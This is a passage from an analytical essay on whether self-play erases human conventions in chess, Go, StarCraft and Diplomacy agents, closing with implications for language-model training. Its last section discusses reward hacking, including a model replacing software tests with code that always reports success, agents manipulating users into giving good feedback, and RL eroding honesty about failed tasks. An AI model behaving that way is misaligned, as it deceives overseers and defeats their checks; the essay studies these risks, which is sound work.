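The rise is probably because people look ahead too. For example, a natural recapture may lose a pawn to a two-move trick. A network without search may still give the recapture a high probability, because it is the right move in most similar-looking positions. A good player often sees the trick within a few seconds, and 50 simulations may be enough to find it. The gain from search also grew with rating, which fits this explanation. Search added at most 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for 1500 and 1.1 for 1900. The best setting moved from $c=5$ to $c=2$ for the strongest group, as one would expect if better players respond to smaller differences in value.

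The fall begins when the search responds to differences that people do not notice or care about. With about 35 legal moves, the penalty for departing from the prior has a weight of about 0.17 at $c=2$ and 0.04 at $c=0.5$. Under the simplified update rule used earlier for AlphaGo Zero's training loop, if one move's value is 0.1 higher than another's, a single search multiplies its odds against the other by about 1.8 at $c=2$ and about 11 at $c=0.5$, so at the lower setting an advantage that a club player would never see can override even a strong human preference. Errors in Maia's value estimates also matter more as the prior's influence shrinks.

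Jacob and colleagues also tested each network on players stronger than those it had trained on, and there search improved its predictions even more. Light search seems to change a policy in some of the same ways that people change as they improve. At some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of its games against the same network without search, and still predicted people's moves better. A network can therefore get stronger without playing less like people, at least over the first part of the improvement.

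These experiments keep the network trained on human games frozen, whereas AlphaGo Zero's loop would retrain it on the search results. If one light search makes a policy resemble stronger players, the first rounds of self-play that starts from this network may increase its agreement with experts, and later rounds may reduce it. Measuring agreement only at the beginning and end of training would miss this rise and fall, and could make a network that had moved well beyond the players it learned from look as if it had barely changed.

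A more recent result seems to contradict the benefit of light search. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century. Adding a search of 100 simulations reduced the share of the players' moves it matched from 45.5% to 26.3%. The search gave the prior about as much weight as the middle range of settings in the earlier experiments, where accuracy changed by a point or two, so the 19-point fall must have some other cause. Perhaps Maia-2 estimated values poorly for games so unlike its training data, or the team built the search differently. The result is not good evidence that search in general destroys human-likeness.

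### Predicting the strongest players

Players far above the level of most training data are harder to imitate. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 matches 62% to 63% of the moves of Lichess players rated 2500 to 2800, but only about 60% for those rated 2800 to 3000. Carlson's program, also called Matilda, uses an engine to try to make up the difference.

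Matilda takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely. More than 99% of the time, these include the move the player made. The chess engine Stockfish scores each one, and a small network uses these scores and Maia-3's probabilities to adjust the probabilities. The adjustments are all zero before training, so Matilda starts with the same predictions as Maia-3 and departs from them only where that better fits the training data. On blitz games by players rated over 3000, it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

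This gain could have come from the extra training on elite games rather than the engine scores, so Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with the scores and one without. He compared them by negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the move the person played. The version without scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Adding the scores lowered the negative log-likelihood by a further 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and 9.6% for those above 3000. The scores helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed for tactical reasons and the player had avoided it. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the full model improved on Maia-3 by less than 1%.

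*Matilda* is a preprint by a single author, and its group above 3000 has only 105 players. People who secretly use an engine would produce this same pattern, because an engine's scores would predict their moves very well. Before Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules, those accounts made up between 76% and 98% of the data above 3000. Some undetected cheats may remain.

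His experiment in Go is evidence against cheating as the whole explanation. It uses a network that David Wu, the author of KataGo, released in 2024 to imitate people. The network takes a player's rank as an input and, for professionals, the year. Because expert habits change, this lets researchers compare a program with the professionals of a particular period. KataGo can also use this network in its search to play strongly in a human style. The human habits are stored in a separate network from the one that learned by self-play, so continued self-play cannot erase them.

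Carlson used this network in place of Maia-3 and KataGo's search in place of Stockfish. Search scores gave essentially no help in predicting strong amateurs. For professionals, they reduced the error by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. The earlier games predate AlphaGo's publication, when Go programs were too weak to be worth copying or cheating with, so at least some agreement between experts and engines comes from people calculating well. The samples were small, with about 40,000 professional decisions for training, and the gains were modest compared with those in elite chess.

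### Mistakes that averaging removes

When Maia's weakest networks choose their most probable moves, they play better than the people they imitate. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Suppose ten players rated 1100 reach the same position, four find the best move, and the other six each make a different mistake. The best move is the most common, so a network that plays its top choice will play it every time. It matches four of the ten players, the most any single move could match, but makes none of the other six players' mistakes.

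Move-matching accuracy therefore hides the loss of human errors, because removing them can be the best way to score well. A network can bring the errors back by choosing moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, and it will then blunder about as often as the players it was trained on. It will still not blunder like any one of them, because a real player tends to repeat particular mistakes, while the network mixes the mistakes of thousands of players.

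The strongest Maia, by contrast, plays hundreds of Elo points below the 1900-rated players it imitates, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to calculate. Averaging removes scattered errors, but it can't supply the look-ahead that good players use. The 1100 and 1900 networks therefore differ less in strength than the players they imitate, even though each correctly predicts about half of its own group's moves.

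Individual habits are stable enough to measure. Carlson gave each player a vector of 32 numbers that adjusts the model's predictions, and kept the rest of the model fixed. The vectors reduced the error by 1.4% for players rated 1000 to 1250 but by only 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Weaker players have more plausible-looking moves to choose from, which leaves more room for personal habits. The gains are small, though, and one vector per player may be too simple to capture much. Carlson also reports that earlier work raised accuracy by four to five points by retraining Maia on single players, but this needed at least 5,000 games from each.

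Most tests also miss mistakes made in time trouble. Researchers remove moves made with less than 30 seconds left because they are hard to predict, but human play may differ most from a program's in those moments.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues proposed comparing the overall distribution of a model's moves with a player's, instead of counting exact matches. They represent each move by the boards before and after it, compress that pair to a point on a two-dimensional map, and compare how often the player's and the model's moves land in each region. On this measure, where 0 means identical, the version with search came closest to the real players, although it matched far fewer of their moves. Its distance was 0.101, compared with 0.141 without search. The researchers warn that search and the compression may smooth out differences that matter. A model could also have a similar distribution to a player's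 and still choose the wrong move in most positions, so a better score here cannot make up for a match rate of 26%.

Two programs of equal strength may also make different mistakes. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) paired Maia's 1900 network with a Leela network of similar strength, both without search, against a weak version of Stockfish. When the networks disagreed, a selector chose between their moves. Alone, Maia scored 0.40 points per game and Leela 0.35. The pair scored 0.80 with a selector that played out both moves against the actual opponent before choosing.

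The team did so well partly because the selector was given the outcome of each choice, which would also help a pair of Leela networks. Repeating the experiment with two networks trained the same way would show how much of the gain comes from combining human and self-play training. A more realistic selector, which was given only the position and had learned from game results which network to choose, scored 0.54. That is still well above either network alone, so the two have different strengths, and the position helps predict which will do better.

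## Self-play that starts from human data: StarCraft and Diplomacy

None of the chess and Go studies above continues training a human-trained network by self-play and tracks how human its moves remain. Researchers have come closer with the video game StarCraft II and the board game Diplomacy. For both games, they trained some agents with human data and some without, and tried self-play with and without an anchor policy.

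### AlphaStar's human start

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players act in real time and see the opponent's units only when their own are near enough. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step.

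With so many options, a program can hardly discover strategies by trial and error. For example, a program that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages building them long before the program learns to use them well.

The team therefore began by training a network for each of the game's three races to imitate human players, using 971,000 replays in all from players in the top 22%. They then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. They also summarized the player's strategy in each replay as $z$, which lists the first 20 buildings and units and records what else appeared during the game. Each network received $z$ as an input, so it learned to carry out many different human strategies depending on the $z$ it was given. The imitation agents' average rating was higher than the ratings of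 84% of ranked players.

Reinforcement learning then started from the imitation weights, but the human data stayed in use. Throughout training, the agent was penalized for diverging from the fixed imitation network, as measured by the KL divergence between their action probabilities. Part of the time, the main agents also earned extra reward for following a $z$ taken from a human game. Their opponents included frozen copies of earlier agents and "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. The team regularly reset exploiters to the imitation weights, which kept supplying new opponents that had started from human play. According to DeepMind (2019), this final training began only with agents trained by imitation, not with agents from earlier experiments. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked players.

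### Removing the human data

To see what each use of human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with some of it left out. These runs were smaller than the main one, with a single race, a single map and no exploiters. The ratings come from games against a fixed set of test agents, on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0. (The scale uses a different formula from the chess one, so a given gap doesn't mean the same win rate.)

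| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and $z$ | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which scored 418. In Go, self-play from random weights overtook a network trained on human games within a day.

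The third row matters most for erasure. Reinforcement learning from the imitation weights, without a penalty for leaving human play, added only 84 points to imitation. The KL penalty added another 380, whereas it should have slowed the agent's progress if self-play mainly corrected human mistakes. The unpenalised agent probably dropped human strategies it could not yet use well and then had no practical way to find them again.

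That explanation fits the team's stated aim for the penalty, to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. But the penalty may also have helped by making training more stable. The experiment measured strength rather than agreement with human play, so it is only indirect evidence that the unpenalised agent lost human strategies.

Another of their comparisons shows how easily an agent in self-play can lose the ability to beat strategies that its current opponents no longer use, even as it improves overall. An agent that trained only against the latest agents reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as one that also faced older opponents. However, its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for agents that trained against older versions.

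At least one human habit seems to have survived while training was anchored to human data. AlphaStar could select any set of units on the map, with more flexibility than people have, and could target places outside its camera view more precisely than they can. Vinyals and colleagues write that in practice it did not seem to exploit these advantages, and they credit the human data. Their evidence is a statement by Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the team, that AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman.

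### Why seven players change the problem

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Every turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, or support the move of another unit, including another player's. Attacks usually need support, so players have to cooperate even though only one of them can win. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

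In a balanced game between two players with opposite interests, an optimal strategy guarantees at least an even result on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play can find such a strategy without any information about people. With more players the guarantee disappears, because a good move for one player depends on what the others expect. In Diplomacy, for example, a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so a player who expects a different move wastes the order.

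For example, suppose two allies can attack a neighbour from the north or the south, and the attack works only if both choose the same side. If a share $p$ of players chooses north, and a successful attack is worth $a$ from the north and $b$ from the south, then choosing north pays better on average when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If the sides are equally good, the one most players choose is the better choice, and self-play should strengthen the preference for it. If the south is worth twice as much, the north is still the better choice as long as more than two-thirds of players choose it. So self-play could preserve even a human convention that is worse than the alternative, if it starts out common enough. Self-play from random weights could settle on either side.

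This differs from the chess example, where 3...a6 and the Berlin both work against any opponent and nothing in self-play particularly favors the one people prefer. In a cooperative game, an agent playing with copies of itself is rewarded for sticking to a convention they share, but it can't learn from them which convention people use.

### Diplomacy from random weights

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of game with the same method. Their agent, DORA, started from random weights. At each turn, a policy network proposed actions for each player, and a search looked for an equilibrium among them, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Another step varied these actions to find better ones. The networks then trained on the results, much as AlphaGo Zero's network trained on the results of its search.

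Using no human data, the team first trained DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against five of the best players of that version, including the top-ranked one, and scored 87%, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games.

In the full game, the team played one DORA against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that combined search with networks trained on human games. A player's score is the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so equally strong players average one-seventh, or 14.3%. DORA scored 11.0%. When one SearchBot played six DORAs, it scored 1.1%.

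DORA was therefore strong among its own copies and slightly below average among agents that played like people. A second DORA was trained with a different random seed. When one copy of either agent played with six copies of the other, it scored between 3% and 8%. This is the best evidence that the problem was one of convention, because the two agents learned by the same method, and presumably to about the same strength, but cooperated no better with each other than with strangers.

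### A human start with no anchor

Bakhtin and colleagues also ran self-play from networks trained on human games, with no penalty for departing from human play. Their search does little to preserve human conventions, even though all the copies start with them, which by the reasoning above might have kept them in place. It uses the policy network only to list candidate actions, then starts by treating those actions as equally likely. In the example above, even if 90% of people attack from the north, the search starts at 50%, and a small difference in estimated value can shift it to the south. The human proportions still affect which actions are listed and, through the value network, the estimated value of each.

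The researchers also tried a restricted version in which the original human policy kept proposing the actions during training games. The table shows each agent's score against six SearchBots over the course of training.

| Agent | 50,000 updates | 100,000 updates | 300,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human start, human policy keeps proposing actions | 36.3% | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| Human start, no restriction | not reported | 20.5% | 18.6% |
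| Random start, no restriction | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

Networks of the same design trained only on human games scored 13.9% with search. Self-play raised that score considerably at first and then lowered it. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the 8-point fall in the first row is probably real, while the 2-point fall in the second could be due to chance. Both agents' scores against six copies of DipNet, an older imitation network, also fell.

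Agreement with people may also have risen and then fallen, as the search experiments with Maia suggested it might. The scores can't confirm this, because an agent can score well among human-like players without playing like them.

The last two rows differ only in their starting weights, and after 300,000 updates they were still 15 points apart. This is strong evidence that starting from human data had a lasting effect, but weaker evidence about conventions, because an agent that starts from random weights also has trouble finding good actions. DORA, which has an extra step that helps it find them, reached 11.0%.

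Jacob and colleagues measured how often agents agreed with human players on 226 human games. DORA's preferred order for a unit matched the human player's 29.1% of the time. The restricted agent that started from human data matched 37.8% of the time, which they still considered poor. The 9-point difference suggests that some human influence survived, but this agent also had human proposals throughout training, which may explain part of the difference.

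Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing erasure directly in a later paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They trained an agent called DNVI by self-play, starting from networks that had learned from human games, with no anchor and no restriction on proposals. During training they repeatedly checked how often its policy network, without search, picked the order a person had played in about 630 games held out from the imitation training. The agent moved further from human play as training went on.

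That result shows that self-play in Diplomacy removed some of what the network had learned from people, at least in its average behaviour. Some of the change may be corrected blunders, but an agent that only corrected blunders should have done well among human-like opponents. In games with a mixed population of agents, many of them built from human data, DNVI averaged 15%, against 14% for a similar agent with search and no self-play. DNVI seems to have lost most of what it gained by correcting mistakes because it became harder to cooperate with.

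An earlier attempt had a similar result. According to Jacob and colleagues, reinforcement learning that started from the human-trained DipNet led to a breakdown in cooperation. The agent became stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

### A penalty inside the search

Jacob and colleagues kept human conventions in Diplomacy by putting the anchor in the search itself. Their method, piKL-hedge, gives each player $i$ the utility

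$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of everyone else, $u_i$ the expected reward and $\tau_i$ a policy learned from human games. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of leaving the human policy.

The search runs in rounds. In each, every player draws an action from its current policy, and the search updates $Q(a)$, the average reward that each action would have earned so far against the others' choices. The next policy is

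$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa + \lambda}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero over the rounds. At $\kappa = 0$ this is the fixed-anchor rule derived earlier for a single player. Here, however, the other players' policies also stay near the human one, so the anchor influences an agent twice. It raises the cost of an unusual action and also lowers the expected reward of one that depends on other people replying in an unusual way.

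Under the fixed-anchor rule, if people choose A nine times as often as B, B becomes more likely than A only if its advantage exceeds $\lambda \ln 9$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ that is 22 percentage points of the final score, more than an average player's entire share. At $\lambda = 0.001$ it is 0.22 percentage points.

In tests on human games, the agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ matched people's orders about as often as the imitation network did. Against six copies of that network, it scored 1.4 times as much as the network itself did. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the agent beat unpenalised search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Unlike in chess and Go, the search did not clearly predict people better than imitation alone. In a mixed pool of agents, the version with $\lambda = 0.001$ averaged 32.9% and the unpenalised one 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could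 easily be chance.

These experiments, like those in chess and Go, kept the networks fixed, so they don't show what happens when the networks train on the search's results.

### Diplodocus

The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, applied the penalty during self-play, with the human policy as a fixed anchor throughout training. The search drew a separate $\lambda$ for each player in each round instead of using one value for everyone, so it modelled a population in which some players follow human habits closely and others mostly pursue reward. Of the two versions, Diplodocus-Low trained with $\lambda$ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

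In actual games, both versions modelled all players with values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1, but chose their own actions with $\lambda = 0.0001$, except on the first turn. At that setting, an advantage of about 0.02 percentage points in expected reward is enough to outweigh a 9 to 1 human preference for another action. The agent therefore expected other players to act like humans, but was almost free to maximise reward in its own choices.

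Bakhtin and colleagues compared several agents in the mixed population and then entered four of them in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one.

| Agent | Human data used in training | Average score among programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
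| Diplodocus-Low | Fixed anchor | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Fixed anchor | 28% | 27% |
| DNVI-NPU | Human start, human policy proposes actions | 20% | did not play |
| BRBot | Six opponents that imitate people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Human start only | 15% | did not play |
| HedgeBot | Imitation only, with search | 14% | did not play |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Diplodocus-High came first and Diplodocus-Low third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, after a correction for the strength of their opponents. DORA came 32nd. The standard errors in the human tournament were 3 to 4 points for the agents, so the results do not establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. They do separate it from DORA. (The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.)

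Three expert players judged anonymised games from the tournament, seven for each agent. Two of them called Diplodocus-High the most human-like, and the third chose Diplodocus-Low. They disagreed a lot about quality. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, though they were looking at different games. The experts knew they were judging programs, so their expectations of how programs play may have affected which agents seemed human-like to them.

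BRBot shows that an agent can learn to do well among people without learning to play like them. During its training, one player learned to maximise reward, with no anchor to human play, while the other six imitated people. BRBot did fairly well against real people, but one expert described it as very non-human. It signalled cooperation to everyone at once, which made the signals uninformative, and it sometimes supported moves that harmed its own position. This presumably worked often enough against opponents that copied average human behaviour.

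### What pays for a convention

The Diplomacy results give some support to the idea that human conventions disappear under self-play unless something rewards the agent for keeping them. DNVI, which had no anchor, moved away from human play, while Diplodocus-High still agreed closely with people as its score rose a great deal. AlphaStar's ratings point the same way, since the penalty raised them much more than the human start alone did.

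After 300,000 updates, though, the human start still made a large difference to how well an unanchored agent did among human-like opponents. The published curves and scores show a decline, but not whether it would have continued to the level of an agent trained from random weights. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the equilibrium self-play reaches depends on where it starts, and that some equilibria suit human-like players much better than others. If they are right, the human start determines the broad kind of play the agent ends up with, even if many details change.

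Self-play also produces some human-like behaviour on its own. DORA trained without any human games and still matched 29.1% of people's orders, although a unit has 26 valid orders on average. One expert thought that its attempts to signal support were pretty good, but that it misjudged how people would respond and did not account for players who take revenge. Diplomacy's rules make support useful, so any strong agent will discover it. Which ally to support and how long to hold a grudge depend more on the people playing.

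Researchers have also tried to train agents that cooperate well with people without using human data. According to the 2022 Diplodocus paper, these methods have had some success in simplified settings but have not yet matched people in large cooperative games. Agents trained by ordinary self-play from scratch also did poorly with human partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints. As in Diplomacy without talking, a hint in Hanabi is useful only if both players read it the same way.

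The same problem arises in driving. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the human convention about who goes first. Cars trained from random weights by self-play, with a penalty for collisions, could settle on any consistent order. They could all learn to let the last car to arrive go first, which would avoid crashes in simulation but be dangerous among human drivers.

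A driving agent that started from human data might keep human conventions better than the Diplomacy agents did. Nearly every driver follows the usual order at a stop sign, and breaking it can cause a crash. So in self-play among copies that all began with this convention, any car that abandoned it would immediately be worse off. Human Diplomacy players differ much more in whom they support and when, and a failed signal often wastes only an order. If the threshold above is a fair guide, self-play is most likely to preserve conventions that almost everyone follows and that are harmful to break, as long as training starts from the human proportions and does not reset them at every turn, as the unanchored Diplomacy search did.

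## What the game results imply for language models

Language models go through roughly the same stages as AlphaGo Fan's networks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Finally, they train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as reaching the right result in a maths problem. Some of the methods are related too. Hassabis writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's language model, use techniques that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero. People who use the history of game programs to forecast how language models will develop have reached very different conclusions.

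### Human data as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want language models to recover what AlphaZero had, "an agent's ability to self-discover its own knowledge". In what they call the era of simulation, programs like AlphaZero taught themselves, but only on closed problems with one precisely defined reward. In the era of human data, language models learned to do far more kinds of task but lost that ability. In the coming era of experience, agents would handle many kinds of task and also discover knowledge for themselves, by learning mostly from what happens when they act in the world.

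Silver and Sutton argue that a system that only imitates people can't find theorems or technologies that nobody has found yet. If experts then reward its answers by judging them before anyone has tried them out, it can't learn a strategy that the experts undervalue. They would replace those judgments with measured consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor. They also expect imitation to pass on mistaken ways of thinking. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and it could correct that mistake only by testing its assumptions against the world.

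The games support part of Silver and Sutton's argument. AlphaGo's self-play policy beat the policy that imitated people, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger still without any human games. But AlphaGo Master started from human games and still beat the best professionals, and in StarCraft the agent without human data was far weaker than one that only imitated people. Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, also learned first from people. It trained on about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. So the evidence is for a ceiling on systems that only imitate people. The games offer no evidence about the limits of human raters, because none of these programs learned from people's ratings of its moves.

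Silver still holds this view. According to Physics World, he told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that providing the knowledge that humans already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI". *Learning from experience* (2026), a blog post, reports that he has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, and presents his paper with Sutton as the idea behind the company.

### Motives without imitation

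In *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents will come to learn mainly from experience, but he expects such agents to be indifferent to people.

Byrnes argues that pretraining is unusual because it turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in a text is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that context, and it picks up the human tendencies in the text in the same way. An agent that learns from consequences gets only information from watching people. If it sees a man queue and come away with ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to do what others do, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to write down as a reward. Without such a reward,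 he expects an agent to act kindly only as long as kindness helps it get what it wants.

Byrnes's argument is about systems that get all or nearly all of their tendencies from reinforcement learning. Among the Go programs, that describes AlphaGo Zero, which had no human habits to lose. The argument therefore gives little evidence about whether reinforcement learning removes human motives from a model that already has them. Byrnes comes closer to that question when he notes that language models have shown a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning. By July 2026, in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he was excluding today's language models from the argument because he thinks they choose their actions mostly by imitation.

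Byrnes's example from games is a program that an evolutionary algorithm trained to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. It won by requesting moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. Byrnes points out that every such program has a ruthless objective, and that this is harmless only because the program can't act outside its game. This fairly describes a reward for winning, but it doesn't show what the same reward would do to a program that had first learned how people play.

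Silver and Sutton propose letting user feedback adjust the reward, so that people could correct a bad one by trial and error, though they say this can't guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes replies that adjusting the reward doesn't help if every reward the adjustment could produce would lead to dangerous behaviour. The Diplomacy results give some reason to think feedback could matter, because human conventions lasted longer when something in training rewarded them. But the anchor in those experiments was a fixed policy that the agent couldn't influence, whereas an agent in the world might find it easier to manipulate users into giving good feedback than to earn it.

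### Copying the loop to preserve good behaviour

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same program. He describes its loop in general terms. A quick policy is weak by itself, a slow procedure calls it many times to reach better decisions, and training teaches the quick policy to predict those decisions. In Go, the slow procedure is tree search. A question-answering system could break a question into parts, answer each part with the current model, and combine the answers.

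This approach is attractive because nobody has to write a reward that captures everything people care about. AlphaGo Zero moves towards a policy that its slow procedure, tree search, no longer changes. If a slow procedure makes a policy more capable and preserves its good intentions, those intentions should last through any number of rounds, provided the first policy was close enough to good. Christiano does not think tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would meet this condition, but he thinks letting a well-meaning policy "think longer" might.

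Each part of the loop would need oversight. A commenter on the essay objected that even if the slow procedure is safe, an arbitrary training step isn't, because the network may learn something other than the decisions it was shown. In a reply that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the general assumption that a system made of well-intentioned parts is itself well-intentioned. In his counterexample, the parts together carry out an optimisation method that none of them understands, so none can tell whether it is doing good or harm.

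The experiments with Maia give Christiano's idea modest support, because a light search made the networks stronger without making them worse at predicting people. But the experiments did not include retraining the networks on the search results, and small losses add up over many rounds of retraining. If each round kept 99% of some disposition, about 37% would remain after 100 rounds, even though each version would be almost the same as the one before it. Overseers would therefore need to compare each version with the original as well as with the previous version.

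### Reasons to expect language models to stay close to people

In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has changed language models much less than its share of training compute suggests. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token of text. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single right-or-wrong verdict, which carries at most one bit of information. He estimates that if reinforcement learning took half of the training compute, it might still supply only 0.01% of what the model learns.

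Byrnes finds further evidence in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The reward in reinforcement learning generally depends only on the answer, so it does not keep the reasoning readable. If this training had remade the models, their reasoning should have drifted towards tokens that look random, but it is still mostly legible, though sometimes strange. He adds that companies still pay for new human examples for models to imitate.

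In an exchange below the essay, he contrasts this with AlphaZero, which he says took 72 hours to surpass what chess and Go players had learned over centuries. (In DeepMind's papers, the 72-hour run was AlphaGo Zero's, in Go.) He writes that language models absorb what people already know and then adjust it slightly at the end. Mathematicians with the right background can usually follow a language model's new proof quickly, whereas a teenager starting number theory needs years of study to follow an expert's notes.

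A model can still gain a great deal from small adjustments. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will almost never solve the problem. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 95%, the model will succeed in about 36% of attempts, even though it could already take every step before the training. AlphaGo's self-play policy may have gained some of its strength in the same way, by putting more probability on moves it already preferred.

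The argument's weak point is that the amount of information is a poor measure of importance. One commenter points out that goals and dispositions may take very little information to describe, yet matter far more for safety than the millions of facts a model learns in pretraining. Byrnes answers that pretraining also supplies goals. A model that has only learned to continue text may complete "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and the same tendency can produce real actions once the model can use tools. But he agrees that he can't calculate from first principles how quickly reinforcement learning might dilute a model's niceness.

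Counting information this way would also have suggested that self-play contributed little to AlphaGo Fan. Its self-play games supplied at most 1.28 million bits about who won, while the imitation stage used 29.4 million human moves, yet the self-play policy was much stronger than the imitation policy. This shows that a little information can change results a lot, but it does not show the same for dispositions, which DeepMind did not measure.

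Another commenter relays a colleague's summary of research on post-training, the stages after pretraining. According to the summary, post-training changes little overall, and the finished model stays close in KL divergence to the pretrained one on pretraining text. That comparison resembles testing a self-play network on positions from human games. A model could stay close on pretraining text and still behave differently on the tasks it practiced in reinforcement learning, such as a long programming job.

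### How far the analogy holds

In Go, the rules determine who won, and a program inside the simulator can get the reward only by winning. Some tasks for language models come close to this, such as formal proofs that a computer can check. Others don't, such as Byrnes's example of a reward for passing software tests, which a model can collect by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. Training discourages whatever earns less reward, so with a faulty check it can remove good habits as efficiently as self-play removes bad moves.

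AlphaGo Zero also had a search that found better moves than its network did. Much reinforcement learning for language models has no equivalent. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and a scoring rule gives each a reward $r_i$. The method then computes an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. This is close to the rule in AlphaGo Fan's self-play stage, with the group's average as the standard of comparison, so the model will likewise rarely discover an approach that its human training made very improbable. That should make a human start more durable than it would be under AlphaGo Zero's loop. Go has another advantage that a commenter on Christiano's essay describes, which is that somebody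 wins even a game between two random players. A model with no idea how to solve a hard problem may get the same reward for every answer, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

The tasks in reinforcement learning may also differ from the situations in which people use the model. Developers can most easily score mathematics and programming, but people also use language models for conversation and advice. A disposition that appears only in conversation may survive because training never tests it, or it may shift as a side effect, since the same weights produce the model's behaviour everywhere. AlphaGo Zero had a similar gap, because it trained only on positions that its own choices led to. Byrnes expects the agents in Silver and Sutton's proposal to differ because they would keep learning while they act. They could adapt to an unfamiliar situation after meeting it, unless they had already done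 something irreversible or avoided the situation on purpose.

GRPO can include an anchor. Its objective subtracts

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. A reference that never changes works like the fixed human policy in Diplomacy, while one that developers keep updating only slows the change. The penalty also protects some things better than others. Raising an answer's probability from one in 10,000 to 50% costs more than five times as much as settling on one of two answers that the reference considered equally likely. It therefore guards against strange answers better than it preserves the variety of human ones.

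The games suggest that what happens to a disposition depends most on whether it affects the reward. A polite tone probably does not affect whether a mathematical answer is right, so training may keep or lose it by chance, as self-play may with a preference between two equally good replies to the Ruy Lopez. Reluctance to tamper with a test does affect the reward if tampering would earn it. With a moving anchor, even a strong preference soon gives way once the alternative scores consistently better, so the human dispositions most at risk are those that lower a model's reward, such as honesty about a failed task. Rewarding those dispositions directly would counter this, as long as raters or automatic checks could recognise them.

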